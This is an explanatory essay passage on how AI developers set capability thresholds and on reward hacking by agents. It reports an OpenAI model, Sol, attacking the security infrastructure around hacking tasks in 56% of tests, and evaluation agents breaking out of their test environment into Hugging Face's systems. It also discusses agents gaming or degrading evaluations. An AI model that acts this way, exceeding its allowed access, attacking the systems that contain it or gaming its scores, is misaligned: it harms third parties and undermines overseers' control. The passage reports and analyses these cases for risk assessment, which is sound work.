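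Developers can test such abilities without knowing the baseline probability of anything. But these tests show what a model can do when asked, which can be quite different from what it does unasked. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking tasks in a simulated environment to see whether they would attack the surrounding security infrastructure instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, run without production safeguards, tried to do so in 56% of tests, while Astra, the more capable hacker, never did.

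Crossing one of these thresholds obliges the company to add safeguards, but it doesn't mean that disaster is likely. An outside summary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, notes that a High rating in cybersecurity already triggers security controls, and safeguards against misuse before a public release. For Astra, OpenAI required protection from malicious users and from unauthorized actions by the model. It then judged the remaining risk low enough to release the model. Removing the safeguards would change that judgement, even though the model's distance in bits from its base policy would stay the same.

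Ability thresholds also miss some of the damage ordinary software can do. Knight's faulty order router, for example, had no biological, hacking or self-improvement abilities.

### How near are today's systems?

Marklund and colleagues observe that most reward hacking in the earlier literature was benign, and they list several researchers who doubt that AI is heading for catastrophe. One of them, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, finds it implausible that a machine could be superintelligent and still lack the common sense to see what people meant. Her argument applies less to systems of middling ability, which might do damage without having that common sense. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope argued in a 2023 essay that AI is easy to control, partly because developers can inspect and adjust a neural network directly, which nobody can do with a human brain.

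A simpler reason for optimism about ad rankers and fast trading programs is that neither can carry out the kind of plan the catastrophe arguments describe, such as the imaginary coding agent's tampering with the power grid. More search wouldn't give them new kinds of action. Scams and crashes are still possible, but a few extra bits of selection don't seem to be the main cause of either.

The case for concern is stronger for agents. Aouad and colleagues expect overoptimization to get worse as agents run for longer, with potentially catastrophic results. Wang and Huang conjecture that, above some threshold of capability, agents go from gaming an evaluation to degrading it, but they offer only a partial formal analysis and don't estimate where the threshold lies. Sol's attacks on the infrastructure around its tasks look like an early form of this behaviour. Astra, the stronger model, made no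 such attempts, apparently because OpenAI had trained it to respect restrictions. This is evidence against a threshold that depends on capability alone.

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI treated the danger as near enough to slow down its work. Agents running one of its hacking evaluations had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks and was still holding back its largest planned run. It named reward hacking, deception and unauthorized access as growing risks and concluded that it needed an approach that went beyond its current framework. It restarted the large run on August 28, after tightening its security requirements.

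The agents that attacked Hugging Face were probably below Critical, OpenAI's top cybersecurity threshold, because Astra was not involved and OpenAI had rated its previous models High. The agents had a difficult task, a score to raise and a way out of the test environment.
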